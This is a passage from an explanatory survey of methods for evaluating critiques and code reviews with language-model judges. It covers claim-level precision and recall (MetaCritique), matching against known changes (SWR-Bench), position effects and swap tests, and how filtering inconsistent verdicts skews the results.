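| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.17 | 0.16 |

Only the reference changed here, so it must have caused the gain. Three of the four models improved a good deal, though GPT-4-turbo still fell short of the average human expert, at 0.79. GPT-3.5-turbo barely improved, perhaps because a judge needs some skill to use a reference. The strongest judge in this group gained the most, although a judge that could find every flaw unaided would gain nothing. The scores are absolute and come from models of 2023 and 2024, so they do not show how much a reference would help a current model choose between two critiques.

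Agreement with human scores also depends on the subject being critiqued. Averaged over all the models that Lan and colleagues tested, with references supplied, it was about 0.25 on the two coding tasks but only 0.03 on five language tasks, such as summarising and open-ended chat. This is encouraging for critiques of code, where a claim about a bug is often plainly true or false.

McAleese and colleagues also found that critics trained without the programs with inserted bugs did much worse on both kinds of bug, according to an automated version of the ratings with GPT-4 as the judge. They suspect that raters disagreed too much without a known bug, which made the reward model less reliable.

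But known bugs can also bias the training. CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A rater with one bug in mind may undervalue a critique that finds a different one. The contractors who inserted the bugs then rated critiques of the same programs, including a "gold" critique made from their own descriptions. They typically scored the gold critique higher than independent raters did. For the final evaluation, the researchers made sure that nobody rated their own critique.

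### Counting claims

An overall rating does not show how a judge weighed truth against coverage. Sun, Li and colleagues (2024), in *The Critique of Critique*, replace it with a calculation that they call MetaCritique. Their method has a model check small claims and leaves the weighing to a formula:

1. GPT-4 writes its own answer to the question and its own critique of the original answer. These serve as the reference answer and the reference critique.
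2. GPT-4 splits the critique under test and the reference critique into atomic claims, each of which makes a single point and can stand alone.
3. For each claim in the critique under test, GPT-4 decides whether it is true, using the question, the original answer and the reference answer. The share of true claims is the precision, *P*.
4. For each claim in the reference critique, GPT-4 decides whether the critique under test states or implies it. The share that it covers is the recall, *R*.
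5. The final score is the harmonic mean of the two, known as F1:

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*)

Suppose critique A makes five claims, four of them true, and covers three of six reference points. Critique B makes two claims, both true, and covers two of the six.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 | Ordinary average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critique A | 4/5 = 0.80 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Critique B | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.67 |

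Critique A wins on F1, but critique B would narrowly win on the ordinary average. F1 is a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so a critique cannot make up for poor coverage with perfect accuracy. The clearest example is critique 2 of the /safedir function, whose precision of 1 and recall of 0 average to 0.5 but give an F1 of 0. Critique 1 has an F1 of about 0.57. F1 therefore gives the same ranking as the programmer who would rather close the hole and put up with one false alarm, but this preference comes from the choice of mean rather than from the facts about the critiques.

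Sun and colleagues' data also show that two kinds of critic can reach the same F1 with different precision and recall. They applied the method to 100 human critiques and 200 critiques by 2023 models, with people making the true-or-false decisions.

| | Claims per critique | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human critiques | 3.3 | 85.4% | 51.0% | 58.2% |
| Model critiques | 8.1 | 71.1% | 54.4% | 58.2% |

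The models wrote more than twice as much as people did and had slightly better coverage, but they were right less often. Pooled over all the claims, these figures imply roughly 0.4 false claims in a typical human critique and 2.3 in a typical model critique. A reader who has to investigate each false claim would be unlikely to consider the two equally good, regardless of their F1 scores.

A more serious weakness is that every claim counts the same. One of the paper's examples is a puzzle in which "Kevin is far more physically versatile than Nick" because one of them is an injured athlete in bed. A model wrongly answers that the injured man is Kevin. The critique under test calls this answer correct and asks only for a clearer explanation. It is wrong on the point that matters most, yet five of its seven claims are true and it covers two of five reference points, so its F1 is 20/39, or 0.51.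 (The paper prints 10/39, half of what its formula gives.) That is slightly more than critique B above scores for two true and relevant remarks.

Counting every claim equally also rewards padding. If critique A adds five true but trivial claims, nine of its ten claims are true, and its F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.64 even though it is more tedious to read. CriticGPT's raters could mark such a critique down for nitpicks, but MetaCritique's score does not account for them.

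### MetaCritique against a direct choice

Sun and colleagues also compared their method with the simpler approach of asking GPT-4 which of two critiques is better. They gave GPT-4 the question, the answer and both critiques, and told it to consider accuracy, factuality, comprehensiveness, relevance and conciseness. It could choose either critique or call a tie. They scored each method by how often it picked the critique that ranked higher in a human gold standard.

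MetaCritique agreed with the gold standard more often than GPT-4's direct choice did, even when it used weaker, openly available models to check the claims. MetaCritique's lead over GPT-4 scoring one critique at a time was 44 percent. Using precision or recall alone worked somewhat less well than combining them.

However, the gold standard favours MetaCritique. Its human annotators marked atomic claims as true or false and reference points as covered or not, and the researchers calculated F1 from those marks instead of asking which critique the annotators preferred. GPT-4 had also written the reference answers and reference critiques that the annotators used, and had split the critiques into claims. MetaCritique therefore only had to reproduce the annotators' marks and apply the same formula, and GPT-4 matched about 88 percent of their true-or-false decisions. The direct judge had neither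 the references nor the formula. If it preferred a critique for identifying the one serious error, but the other critique had a higher F1, the test counted its choice as wrong.

The experiment shows that GPT-4 could check small claims about as well as a person, but not that people prefer critiques with a higher F1. The same researchers also ran a test that does not depend on the formula. GPT-4 revised each answer using each critique, and both GPT-4 and human raters tended to prefer the revision made with the critique that MetaCritique rated higher.

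This evidence covers question answering, reasoning, summarising and entailment (whether one sentence follows from another), but not code. The researchers also warn that recall makes little sense for creative tasks, where many suggestions could be equally good and no reference critique could contain them all.

*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) still uses this approach, with a prompt that has a model calculate precision, recall and F1 for critiques that compare two responses. But its precision counts only points that match the human feedback, as *EnGRICH*'s checklist does, so a true remark that no human made lowers the score. Suppose three of critique A's claims match the three reference points it covers, and its fourth true claim matches no reference point. Its precision drops from 4/5 to 3/5 and its F1 from 0.62 to 0.55, while critique B's F1 stays at 0.50. This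 kind of precision is easier to check because the judge only has to compare two texts. A separate prompt in the paper asks for a score between 0 and 1 for how accurately a critique describes the actual responses. That score doesn't depend on what the humans noticed, but it again relies on the model's overall impression.

### Matching code reviews to known changes

For code, *SWR-Bench* provides a fairer test of counting, because its human experts were free to choose whichever of two reviews they thought better. The study starts from a list of changes that the original human reviewers requested in each pull request. Gemini 2.5 Pro extracted these changes from the discussion and the later edits, and human annotators checked them. To assess a new review, another model splits it into separate comments and decides which known changes each comment identifies. A known change the review identifies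 is a hit, and a comment that matches no known change is a false alarm.

The researchers then tried two methods of predicting the experts' choices in 1,000 pairs of reviews. One picked the review with more hits and fewer false alarms. The other had the model score each review's general quality from 1 to 10 and picked the one with the higher score.

They measured agreement with *Cohen's kappa*, which corrects for agreement by luck. If two judges agree on a share *p* of cases, and would agree on a share *c* by chance, then

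kappa = (*p* − *c*) / (1 − *c*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

| | Kappa with the three experts |
|---|---|
| Matching against known changes | 0.53–0.62 |
| General score from 1 to 10 | 0.31–0.45 |
| The experts with one another | 0.56–0.63 |

Matching predicted an expert's choice almost as well as another expert did. BLEU, an older measure that counts shared words and phrases, did worse than chance, with a kappa between −0.35 and −0.41. The experts evidently did not value reviews for using wording similar to the original discussion.

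As the paper describes the two methods, only matching uses the list of known changes, so its advantage may come from the list as much as from the counting. That would fit what McAleese and colleagues and Lan and colleagues found about reference flaws. The model also judged each review separately, so the experiment doesn't show how a direct choice between two reviews would compare.

The method depends on the list of known flaws being complete. If the original reviewers missed a bug and a model finds it, the model's comment counts as a false alarm. Half of the pull requests have no known flaw, so every comment on those counts against the critic. To reduce this problem, the researchers removed pull requests whose bugs had come to light in later fixes. They also examined 100 supposed false alarms about how the code behaves. Of these, 48 percent failed to account for the surrounding code. For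 example, one comment said that unpacking a variable might fail, although the same change already ensured that the variable was a tuple. Another 17 percent treated a large change as risky in itself, 16 percent were too vague to act on, and 13 percent did not take the project's conventions into account. Real bugs that the reviewers had missed are not among the main categories, so the list seems fairly complete for bugs. It is probably less complete for design, where one reviewer may ask for a change that another would not.

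By this measure, the critics of 2025 produced many false alarms. GPT-5 had the best F1 from a single review, about 21 percent, and only 15 percent of its comments matched a known change. Recall also fell steeply when pull requests had more known changes. With one reviewing tool and Gemini 2.5 Pro, it was 38 percent for pull requests with one known change and 9 percent for those with five or more.

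However, *SWR-Bench* also shows that a critic can improve its coverage without losing precision. Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed each pull request ten times, then merged the results and dropped suggestions it judged mistaken. Recall rose from 13.9 to 30.4 percent and F1 from 15.3 to 21.9 percent, which implies that precision stayed at about 17 percent. The merged review caught more because separate runs found different flaws. The trade-off in the CriticGPT study therefore applies to a critic with a fixed amount of computation, and more computation can improve the trade-off.

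### Asking a model which review comment is more useful

A critique can be true and cover the main flaw but still be of little use. Ben Sghaier, Tufano and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reward Models for Guiding Code Review Comment Generation*, give the example of a short function that uses four lines for a test it could do in one. A reviewer who writes "The code is unnecessarily complex and not well-written" is right, but the programmer learns nothing about what to change. Lan and colleagues found that missing or poor suggestions and missed errors were among the most common faults in model critiques, and that critiques with these faults usually received lower scores.

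Ben Sghaier and colleagues trained a model called CoRAL to write more useful code review comments, partly by rewarding it when a second model could use a comment to make the right change to the code. They then had OpenAI's o3-mini compare CoRAL's comments with those of other models. The prompt gave o3-mini the file, the change under review and two comments on it. It defined a useful comment as one that identifies a relevant quality issue, describes it clearly and succinctly, and gives the programmer something to act on. o3-mini could pick either comment or call them equally useful.

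o3-mini compared CoRAL's comments with those of the same base model trained in the ordinary way. In 1,000 comparisons, it preferred CoRAL's comment 70 percent of the time and the other comment 25 percent, with 5 percent ties. When the other comment came from an earlier system called DISCOREV, it preferred CoRAL's 55 percent of the time and DISCOREV's 39 percent, with 6 percent ties.

To check these verdicts, the researchers judged 100 of the pairs themselves. They agreed with o3-mini in 76 percent of cases, with a kappa of 0.62, which together imply that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 37 percent. With only 100 pairs, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 68 to 84 percent.

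This is similar to the agreement among the experts in *SWR-Bench*, but the tasks are too different for a close comparison. Those experts compared whole reviews, in which coverage matters a great deal, while the judges here chose between single comments, mainly by whether the comment was right and whether a programmer could use it. The human judges had also designed CoRAL and written the prompt's definition of usefulness, so they may have agreed with o3-mini more readily than outside programmers would. Neither they nor the model had a known flaw to check the comments against, so they may sometimes have agreed on comments that sounded useful but described a problem the code did not have.

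## How the order of presentation changes the verdict

The order in which a judge reads two critiques can affect its choice. Suppose a judge compares two critiques of the /safedir function twice, in opposite orders, and picks the first one it reads each time. Its choices don't show a preference for either critique. A change in the verdict caused by the order is called a *position effect*. Researchers look for one with a *swap test*, in which they ask the judge for a verdict in both orders. A verdict that names the same critique both times is *order-consistent*.

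A judge can also change its verdict when the critiques stay in the same order, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. A single change of verdict after the critiques are swapped therefore doesn't prove a position effect.

### How often verdicts change by chance

Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini compare two answers to each of 29 questions, 50 times per question. The *flip rate* is the share of trials that differ from the judge's most common verdict on that question. It averaged 13.6 percent, but the median was 4 percent for one judge and 6 percent for the other. About a quarter of the questions had flip rates above 20 percent, and the highest was 56 percent. A rate above 50 percent is possible because the judge could also call a tie. On the three coding questions, the average was 39 percent for GPT-4o-mini and 22 percent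 for GPT-4.1-mini.

The pairs were difficult to judge because both answers scored more than 9 out of 10 on average. The order varied at random between trials, so the flip rates reflect both chance and any position effect. Setting the *temperature* (how randomly a model picks its words) to zero reduced the flip rates to 2.8 and 7.9 percent. Yagubyan also reports that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer labelled A on 21 of the 29 questions, and treats this as a preference for the first position. But GPT-4o-mini had written all the A answers, so, as the paper acknowledges, the result may instead reflect a preference for its own answers.

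Newer judges also change their verdicts when a comparison is repeated at temperature zero. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran each comparison of answers ten times and found flip rates of 0.13 percent for Claude Haiku 4.5, 4.9 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5 to 10 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a pilot test, one judge's flip rate was 2.86 percent with the answers in one order and 2.89 percent with the order reversed, so position seems to have little effect on this noise.

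A judge shown the same two critiques in both orders may pick different winners by chance or because of their position. If it picks critique X with probability *p* in either order, the probability of different winners is 2*p*(1 − *p*), which is never more than one half. If it ignores the content and picks the first item with probability *q*, the probability of different winners is *q*² + (1 − *q*)², which is never less than one half. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) applied this boundary to a panel of judges that compared answers. Across the panel, 55.4 percent of swapped pairs produced different winners, too many for chance alone. The Llama and Qwen judges fell below 50 percent, so their results could reflect chance, a mild position effect or both.

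### Three measures and an invented judge

*Judging the Judges* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2024) measures chance, order and the direction of the effect separately. The table below shows an invented judge that compares five pairs of critiques, each three times in the original order and once with the critiques swapped.

| Pair | Original order, three trials | Swapped order | Swap test, using the first trial |
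|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first, first, first | second | Same critique |
| 2 | second, second, second | first | Same critique |
| 3 | first, first, first | first | First position both times |
| 4 | first, first, second | first | First position both times |
| 5 | second, second, second | second | Second position both times |

*Repetition stability* is the average share of identical trials that agree with the most common verdict. Here it is (1 + 1 + 1 + 2/3 + 1)/5, or 0.93.

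*Position consistency* is the share of pairs for which the judge names the same critique in both orders. Here it is 2/5, or 0.40.

*Preference fairness* shows which position the judge favours when it is inconsistent. Let *f* be the number of inconsistent pairs that lean towards the first position, *s* the number that lean towards the second, and *n* the number of all pairs. Shi and colleagues multiply each count by its share of the inconsistent pairs, subtract one product from the other, and rescale the result to run from −1 to 1. For two items, this simplifies to

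preference fairness = (*s* − *f*) / *n*

The invented judge scores (1 − 2)/5, or −0.20, a mild lean towards the first position. A score of 0 can mean either that the judge is always consistent or that it favours each position equally often, so it can be interpreted only alongside position consistency.

Most of this judge's verdicts depend on the order in which the critiques are presented. Repeating the questions in the same order would not reveal this, because the judge gives nearly the same verdicts every time. A single swap can also miss it. In pair 4, if we had used the third trial instead of the first, the judge would have named the same critique in both orders and passed.

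### What Shi and colleagues found

Shi and colleagues applied these measures to 15 judges on 22 tasks. The paper reports more than 150,000 evaluations in its abstract but more than 100,000 in its body. The judges compared answers, not critiques. The tasks came from MT-Bench, a set of general questions, and DevBench, a set of software development problems.

| Judge | Consistency, MT-Bench | Fairness, MT-Bench | Consistency, DevBench | Fairness, DevBench |
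|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.83 | −0.13 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.82 | 0.01 | 0.76 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.80 | −0.05 | 0.89 | −0.03 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | −0.12 | 0.80 | −0.12 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 0.57 | 0.18 | 0.23 | 0.75 |

Chance explains only part of the inconsistency. GPT-4 had a repetition stability of 0.97 on MT-Bench over three trials, which implies that two identical runs disagreed about 6 percent of the time. Swapping the order of the answers changed its verdict 18 percent of the time. For Claude 3 Haiku, the figures are about 22 and 43 percent.

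The size and direction of the effect depended on the judge, the task and the models whose answers were compared. Length had little influence, but judges were much more consistent when one answer was clearly better.

However, the way Shi and colleagues measured that gap makes the link look stronger than it is. They calculated each model's win rate against a baseline, counting every inconsistent pair as half a win, and defined the gap as the win rate's distance from one half. Inconsistent verdicts therefore shrink the measured gap. A judge with a consistency of 0.6 cannot produce a gap larger than 0.3, however different the answers are. A fair test of the link needs a measure of quality that does not come from the same verdicts.

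### Judges of 2025 and 2026

The position effect has become small in some newer models, but not all. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges of answers in March and April 2026 and measured how far the first-shown answer's share of wins on MT-Bench was from one half. The distance was 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.004 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.038 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, but 0.083 for GPT-5.4, 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 0.192 for the small Qwen 3 8B. The researchers had predicted that GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 would stay below 0.05 because they reason before answering, but both exceeded it. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B also gave nearly the same verdicts when asked again, like the invented judge above.

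A judge that favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others may score near zero on this measure despite being inconsistent. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) gives a fuller breakdown for twelve judges of answers. On average, they chose the first position in both orders for 15.0 percent of comparisons, chose the second in both orders for 4.2 percent, and kept their verdict for 64.8 percent. The remaining 16 percent were presumably ties in one order and wins in the other. The effect also depended on the criterion in the prompt, and was strongest when judges were asked which response was more relevant and weakest when they were asked which sounded more natural.

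A model's results on one task may be a poor guide to its results on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored a moderate 0.041 in the test by Norman and colleagues, and Ayyagari found its verdicts almost perfectly repeatable. But on SummEval, a benchmark of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 comparisons in which the same model's verdict changed with the order. The model chose whichever item came second in 794 of them and whichever came first in one.

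The order of presentation can affect individual verdicts without changing the overall winner. *AgentLens* (2026) used a judge to compare the work of coding agents in two match-ups, one close and one lopsided. Swapping the sides did not change the direction of any of the five metrics.

### Why inconsistency gathers on close pairs

Brocai and Becker (2026) argue in *Pair Difficulty Matters* that researchers too readily count inconsistent verdicts as mistakes. They start from the Bradley–Terry model, which is the Elo formula with e^(−Δ) in place of the power of ten, where Δ is the difference in strength between the two items.

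When Δ is zero, the judge should choose each item half the time. If it decides independently in each order, it will choose the same item both times only 50 percent of the time. That figure rises to just 54 percent when one item leads by 100 Elo points, and to 83 percent when it leads by 400. A well-calibrated judge that decides this way should therefore often change its choice between orders when the items are close.

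Inconsistent verdicts on close pairs also do little damage to a ranking. Reversing the verdict on a pair changes the log-probability of the result by exactly |Δ|, which is near zero for a close pair because either result fits the model about equally well. When a pair is far apart, a reversed verdict is strong evidence of an error.

To test this, Brocai and Becker had six small models compare pairs of school texts and pairs of student essays. Teachers had ranked the 200 school texts by how easy they were to understand, and the 200 essays had human grades. Brocai and Becker divided the pairs into quarters by the gap between the human ratings. This gap, unlike the one in Shi and colleagues' study, does not depend on the models' verdicts.

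| Judge and texts | Same choice in both orders, all pairs | Closest quarter | Furthest quarter | Inconsistent pairs favouring the first text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini, school texts | 80% | 66% | 96% | 97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, essays | 73% | 62% | 84% | 3% |
| Ministral-3-14B, school texts | 84% | 73% | 97% | 89% |
| Ministral-3-14B, essays | 83% | 77% | 94% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-4B, school texts | 22% | 9% | 46% | 100% |
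| Gemma-3-4B, essays | 34% | 19% | 53% | 100% |

Every judge was more consistent on pairs that were far apart. Gemma-3-4B made the same choice in both orders for only 22 percent of the school-text pairs, yet its ranking correlated with the teachers' at 0.68, close to the 0.69 for GPT-5.4-nano, which was much more consistent. Across the twelve combinations of judge and texts, consistency on the pairs furthest apart predicted how well a judge reproduced the human ranking (correlation 0.90). Overall consistency predicted it less well (0.56), and with so few data points, the weaker correlation could be due to chance.

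The last column of the table weakens the idea that these judges give inconsistent verdicts because they are well calibrated. If the inconsistency were random, a judge would favour the first text in about half of its inconsistent pairs. Instead, each judge almost always favoured one position, and for two of them that position changed between school texts and essays. The judges seem to have chosen by position when they could not tell which text was better. This does little harm if each pair appears in both orders and an inconsistent verdict counts as a tie, but it does real harm if each pair appears only once and the same critic always comes first.

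### Two critiques that find the same flaw

The argument applies directly to critiques that overlap. Suppose one critique says that startswith() lets /safedir_backup/keys.txt through, and another says that the check accepts any neighbouring directory whose name begins with "safedir". Either critique would lead a programmer to fix the same bug. If a judge changes its choice when the critiques swap places, its two verdicts together amount to a tie, which is the right answer.

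If one of the critiques also falsely claims that /safedir/../etc/passwd passes the check, the two still look much alike, but that one is now worse. A judge that interprets abspath() correctly should prefer the other critique in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, it has probably missed the false claim. An inconsistent verdict can therefore mean either that two critiques are equally good or that the judge cannot detect the difference. To tell which, a developer needs pairs where the better critique is known in advance, for example because only one reports the reference flaw.

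Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to be rarer in subjects like mathematics and code, where one can check who is right, provided the candidates differ clearly in skill. Results from formal mathematics suggest that a judge can still find a pair close when one answer is wrong. *FormalRewardBench* (2026) had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect proof. Claude Opus 4.5 was right 85.0 percent of the time when the correct proof came first and 69.7 percent when it came second. For GPT-5.2, the figures were 69.7 and 58.6 percent. Order may well affect verdicts on critiques of difficult code in the same way.

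### When the items are judgments

Nearly all of these measurements come from judges that compared answers, summaries or essays. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* is closer to comparing critiques, because its judge chooses between two judgments of the same response. According to Silva and colleagues, the researchers presented each pair of judgments in both orders and weighted the results by position. They evidently thought the effect of order was large enough to need correcting, but the weighting does not show how often the order changed a verdict.

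Silva and colleagues also cite *Judging with Many Minds* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) as one of the first systematic studies of bias in meta-judging. Several models scored two answers and explained their scores, and a meta-judge then selected the best of these judgments. To test for a position effect, the researchers swapped the two answers and checked whether the final verdict stayed the same. They shuffled the judgments so that their order would not affect the result. The study therefore shows how the order of the answers affects a meta-judge's final verdict, but not how the order of the judgments affects which one it selects.

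On MT-Bench, GPT-4o-mini kept its verdict when the order of the answers changed 79.3 percent of the time when judging on its own, and 82.3 percent when acting as a meta-judge that selected from four models' judgments. DeepSeek-V3 went from 82.1 to 84.0 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B barely changed, from 81.4 to 81.2. With only two judgments to choose from, Llama and DeepSeek-V3 were slightly less consistent than on their own. Adding a meta-judge neither removed nor greatly increased the effect of answer order.

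Another set-up in the same study had a worse result. A critic, whose instructions encouraged it to disagree, criticised a judge's verdict, and the judge could then revise it. After one round, consistency fell from 82.1 to 71.5 percent for DeepSeek-V3 and from 79.3 to 66.7 percent for GPT-4o-mini. A critique can evidently make a verdict less stable, though some of this drop may be chance, because the measure counts every changed verdict and a debate involves more randomly generated text than a single judgment.

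A position effect very probably exists for critiques too, since the same models judge them with similar prompts. Its size is hard to predict. Critiques of one answer often report the same flaw, which should make close pairs common and the judge less consistent. Giving the judge a description of a known bug might make it more consistent, as it raised agreement among the human raters in the study by McAleese and colleagues. The direction of the effect is even harder to predict, because the same judge can favor the first position with one kind of text and the second with another. A developer would have to run the swap test on the particular critiques being compared.

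### Possible causes

One likely cause is the way language models process text. In most of them, *causal masking* lets each word draw only on the words before it, so the model can use the first critique when processing the second, but not the reverse. Models also use position embeddings, numbers that mark where each word stands in the text. Ma and colleagues describe a method called PINE that alters both mechanisms and, according to earlier work, removes the position effect. This is good evidence that the mechanisms make the effect possible, but they do not explain why a model favours the first position on one task and the second on another.

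A judge may also favor an option's label, such as "A", which *CalibraEval* (2024) distinguishes from favoring a position. Most prompts label the first item A, and an ordinary swap test moves the critiques but not the labels, so it can't tell the two biases apart. To separate them, a researcher has to swap the labels independently of the critiques.

The wording of the prompt can also strengthen the effect of order. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) asked judges about each pair four times and looked at cases where the votes split two against two. In some of these, the judge had picked the first-shown item all four times, so the apparent tie was really a position effect. For a Gemma judge, adding a clause known to shift its preference towards the first position raised the rate of these first-position ties from 5.89 to 14.32 percent.

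Asking the judge to reason before it answers has mixed results. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) found that judges had fewer extreme differences between the two orders when they did not reason first, but the average difference grew in some cases.

### Ties and finer scales

The list of permitted verdicts also affects how consistent a judge looks. A judge that guesses at random between the two critiques will pick the same one in both orders half the time. If it can also declare a tie, and guesses each of the three options equally often, its verdicts will match only a third of the time, because a tie in one order and a win in the other counts as inconsistent. Consistency figures from prompts with different options are therefore not directly comparable.

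Zhao, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Council*, tested several sets of answer options with 20 models from 2023 and 2024. The models compared three responses to a personal dilemma, one of which was deliberately generic. Removing the tie option slightly improved consistency at some temperatures but made little difference at temperature zero.

The models were more sensitive to order when they judged on a finer scale. At temperature zero, they chose the same response in both orders 91 percent of the time when they could say only which was better, but 80 percent of the time when they also had to say whether it was slightly or much better. Zhao and colleagues counted a verdict as inconsistent only if the preferred response changed, so stricter counting does not explain the drop. Repeating the question in the same order gave nearly the same stability with both scales, 98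 and 96 percent, so the drop came mainly from the change in order.

This experiment used only three responses to a single dilemma, so it is a weak basis for choosing a scale. In the main study, the same models used the finer scale without ties on 100 dilemmas, and their average consistency was only 49.2 percent. Two models from the same family favored opposite positions. In both orders, Qwen1.5-32B chose the response shown first in 75.5 percent of comparisons, and Qwen1.5-72B chose the one shown second in 72.7 percent.

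Newer judges may rarely call a tie even when they are allowed to. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 compared 7,000 pairs of answers and called a tie in only 3.9 percent. A tie option therefore can't replace a swap test, which can show when a judge has decided a near-tie by the order of the answers.

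## How inconsistent verdicts are filtered out

When a swap test shows that some verdicts depend on the order of the critiques, a developer can discard those verdicts, count them as ties, or ask the judge more questions. The common procedures also differ in how many times they call the judge.

| Procedure | Judge calls per pair | What happens when verdicts disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 1 | Nobody finds out |
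| Swap test, dropping disagreements | 2 | The pair leaves the data |
| Swap test, counting disagreements as ties | 2 | Each critique gets half a win |
| Averaging over both orders | 2 | The stronger preference wins |
| Majority of repeated verdicts | Often 5 to 15 | The most common verdict wins |
| Filtering criterion by criterion | 2 per criterion, plus a final verdict | Only the inconsistent criteria go |

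The experiments below all had judges compare answers or other texts, not critiques, but the same procedures and arithmetic apply to critiques.

### Random order and the swap test

Shuffling the order takes no extra computation and keeps every verdict. Each critic's work comes first about half the time, so over many pairs a position effect favours neither critic. Without shuffling, a judge that simply prefers the first answer can look accurate. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) point out in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* that this happens with CALM, a benchmark of judge biases, because it always shows the better answer first. They shuffled CALM's pairs before using them.

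Random order does not make any single verdict more reliable. The usual swap test comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), in which Zheng, Chiang and colleagues call the judge once in each order. They declare a win only if the judge prefers the same answer both times, and otherwise call a tie. They describe this as the conservative option and random order as the more aggressive one. Other researchers drop inconsistent verdicts instead of counting them as ties.

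How many verdicts the test discards depends on the judge. When Zheng and colleagues gave judges two very similar answers from the same model, GPT-4 was consistent on 65.0 percent of pairs and Claude-v1 on only 23.8 percent. Small models are still often inconsistent. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), the verdicts in the two orders differed for 76.2 percent of 1,120 answer pairs with Llama3-8B and 44.4 percent with Qwen3-4B.

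Larger models from 2026 lose far fewer verdicts to the swap test. Lukassen and colleagues compared the effect of swapping two answers with that of resending the same prompt. For five language models from 2026, swapping changed at most 6 verdicts in 100 beyond those that changed by chance, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. Resending the prompt changed 2 to 9 in 100 of the newer models' verdicts, and a swap test would remove some of those too.

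The same study found a clear position effect in all eight *typed decision models* it tested, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The swap test is more necessary for these models than for the language models of 2026, but it is also cheaper to run. 1,000 judgments cost between 2 and 20 cents, compared with 31 cents to $7.28 for the language models.

### Which guesses survive

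Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs of critiques, with each pair shown in both orders. For 600 pairs, it identifies the better critique in both orders. For the other 400, it guesses, choosing the critique shown first with probability *f*, independently in each order.

A guess survives the swap test only if the judge names the same critique twice, which means choosing the first position once and the second position once. The probability of that is

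2*f*(1 − *f*)

Half of the surviving guesses name the worse critique.

| *f* | Surviving guesses | All surviving verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 200 | 800 | 100 (12.5%) |
| 0.8 | 128 | 728 | 64 (8.8%) |
| 1.0 | 0 | 600 | 0 |

If the critiques were shown in random order with no swap test, the judge would get about 200 pairs wrong whatever the value of *f*. The swap test removes all of these errors when the judge guesses entirely by position, but only half of them when it guesses at random, because two random guesses often pick the same critique.

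A stricter version asks twice in each order and keeps a pair only if all four verdicts agree. This requires four calls per pair and, with *f* = 0.5, leaves 50 guesses, 25 of them wrong. These counts assume that the guesses are independent, but a judge that consistently misreads abspath() in the same way will make the same mistake in all four verdicts.

### The surviving pairs are easier

The swap test removes close pairs more often because judges are less consistent on them. Brocai and Becker's figures for school texts imply that keeping only GPT-5.4-mini's consistent verdicts would reduce the closest quarter of pairs to 21 percent of the data and increase the furthest quarter to 30 percent. With Gemma-3-4B, the closest quarter would shrink to 10 percent and the furthest would make up more than half.

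Verdicts that a judge gives with less confidence are also more likely to change when the answers swap places. In an experiment that Lukassen and colleagues cite, swapping the answers changed 46 percent of the verdicts that a typed decision model called Jev had given with a probability below 0.6, but only three of the 1,293 it had given with a probability of 0.9 or more.

This selection effect makes a judge look more accurate than it is. The judge in the worked example is right on 80 percent of all pairs, but on 87.5 percent of the surviving pairs if *f* is 0.5 and on all of them if *f* is 1. Its ability is the same in both cases, since it can tell the critiques apart in the same 600 pairs. Comparing two judges on their own surviving pairs can therefore favour the one with the stronger position effect.

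The test probably removes many pairs in which both critiques report the same flaw, and others in which one critique makes a false claim that the judge cannot detect. Pairs in which only one critique finds an obvious bug are more likely to remain. A critic trained on the remaining pairs may learn to report bugs but get little practice in not inventing them.

### Dropping hard pairs or calling them ties

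For evaluation, it is usually better to count disagreements as ties than to drop them. Suppose critic A wrote the better critique in 400 of the 600 clear pairs and critic B in the other 200. Counting disagreements as ties gives A an expected win rate of 60 percent for any value of *f*. Dropping them gives A 62.5 percent when *f* is 0.5 and 66.7 percent when *f* is 1. With dropping, the increase in *f* raises A's Elo lead from about 89 points to about 120, only because position influences the judge more.

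Counting close pairs as undecided also does little harm to a ranking, though Brocai and Becker expect close pairs to matter more as judges improve and as people compare leading models of similar quality.

Some procedures need a winner even when the verdicts are inconsistent. *Aspect-wise Pairwise Tournaments for Test-Time Selection* (2026) asks for a verdict in both orders and picks the winner at random if the two disagree. On average this gives the same win rate as treating disagreements as ties, but it adds noise, and half of the randomly picked winners are wrong.

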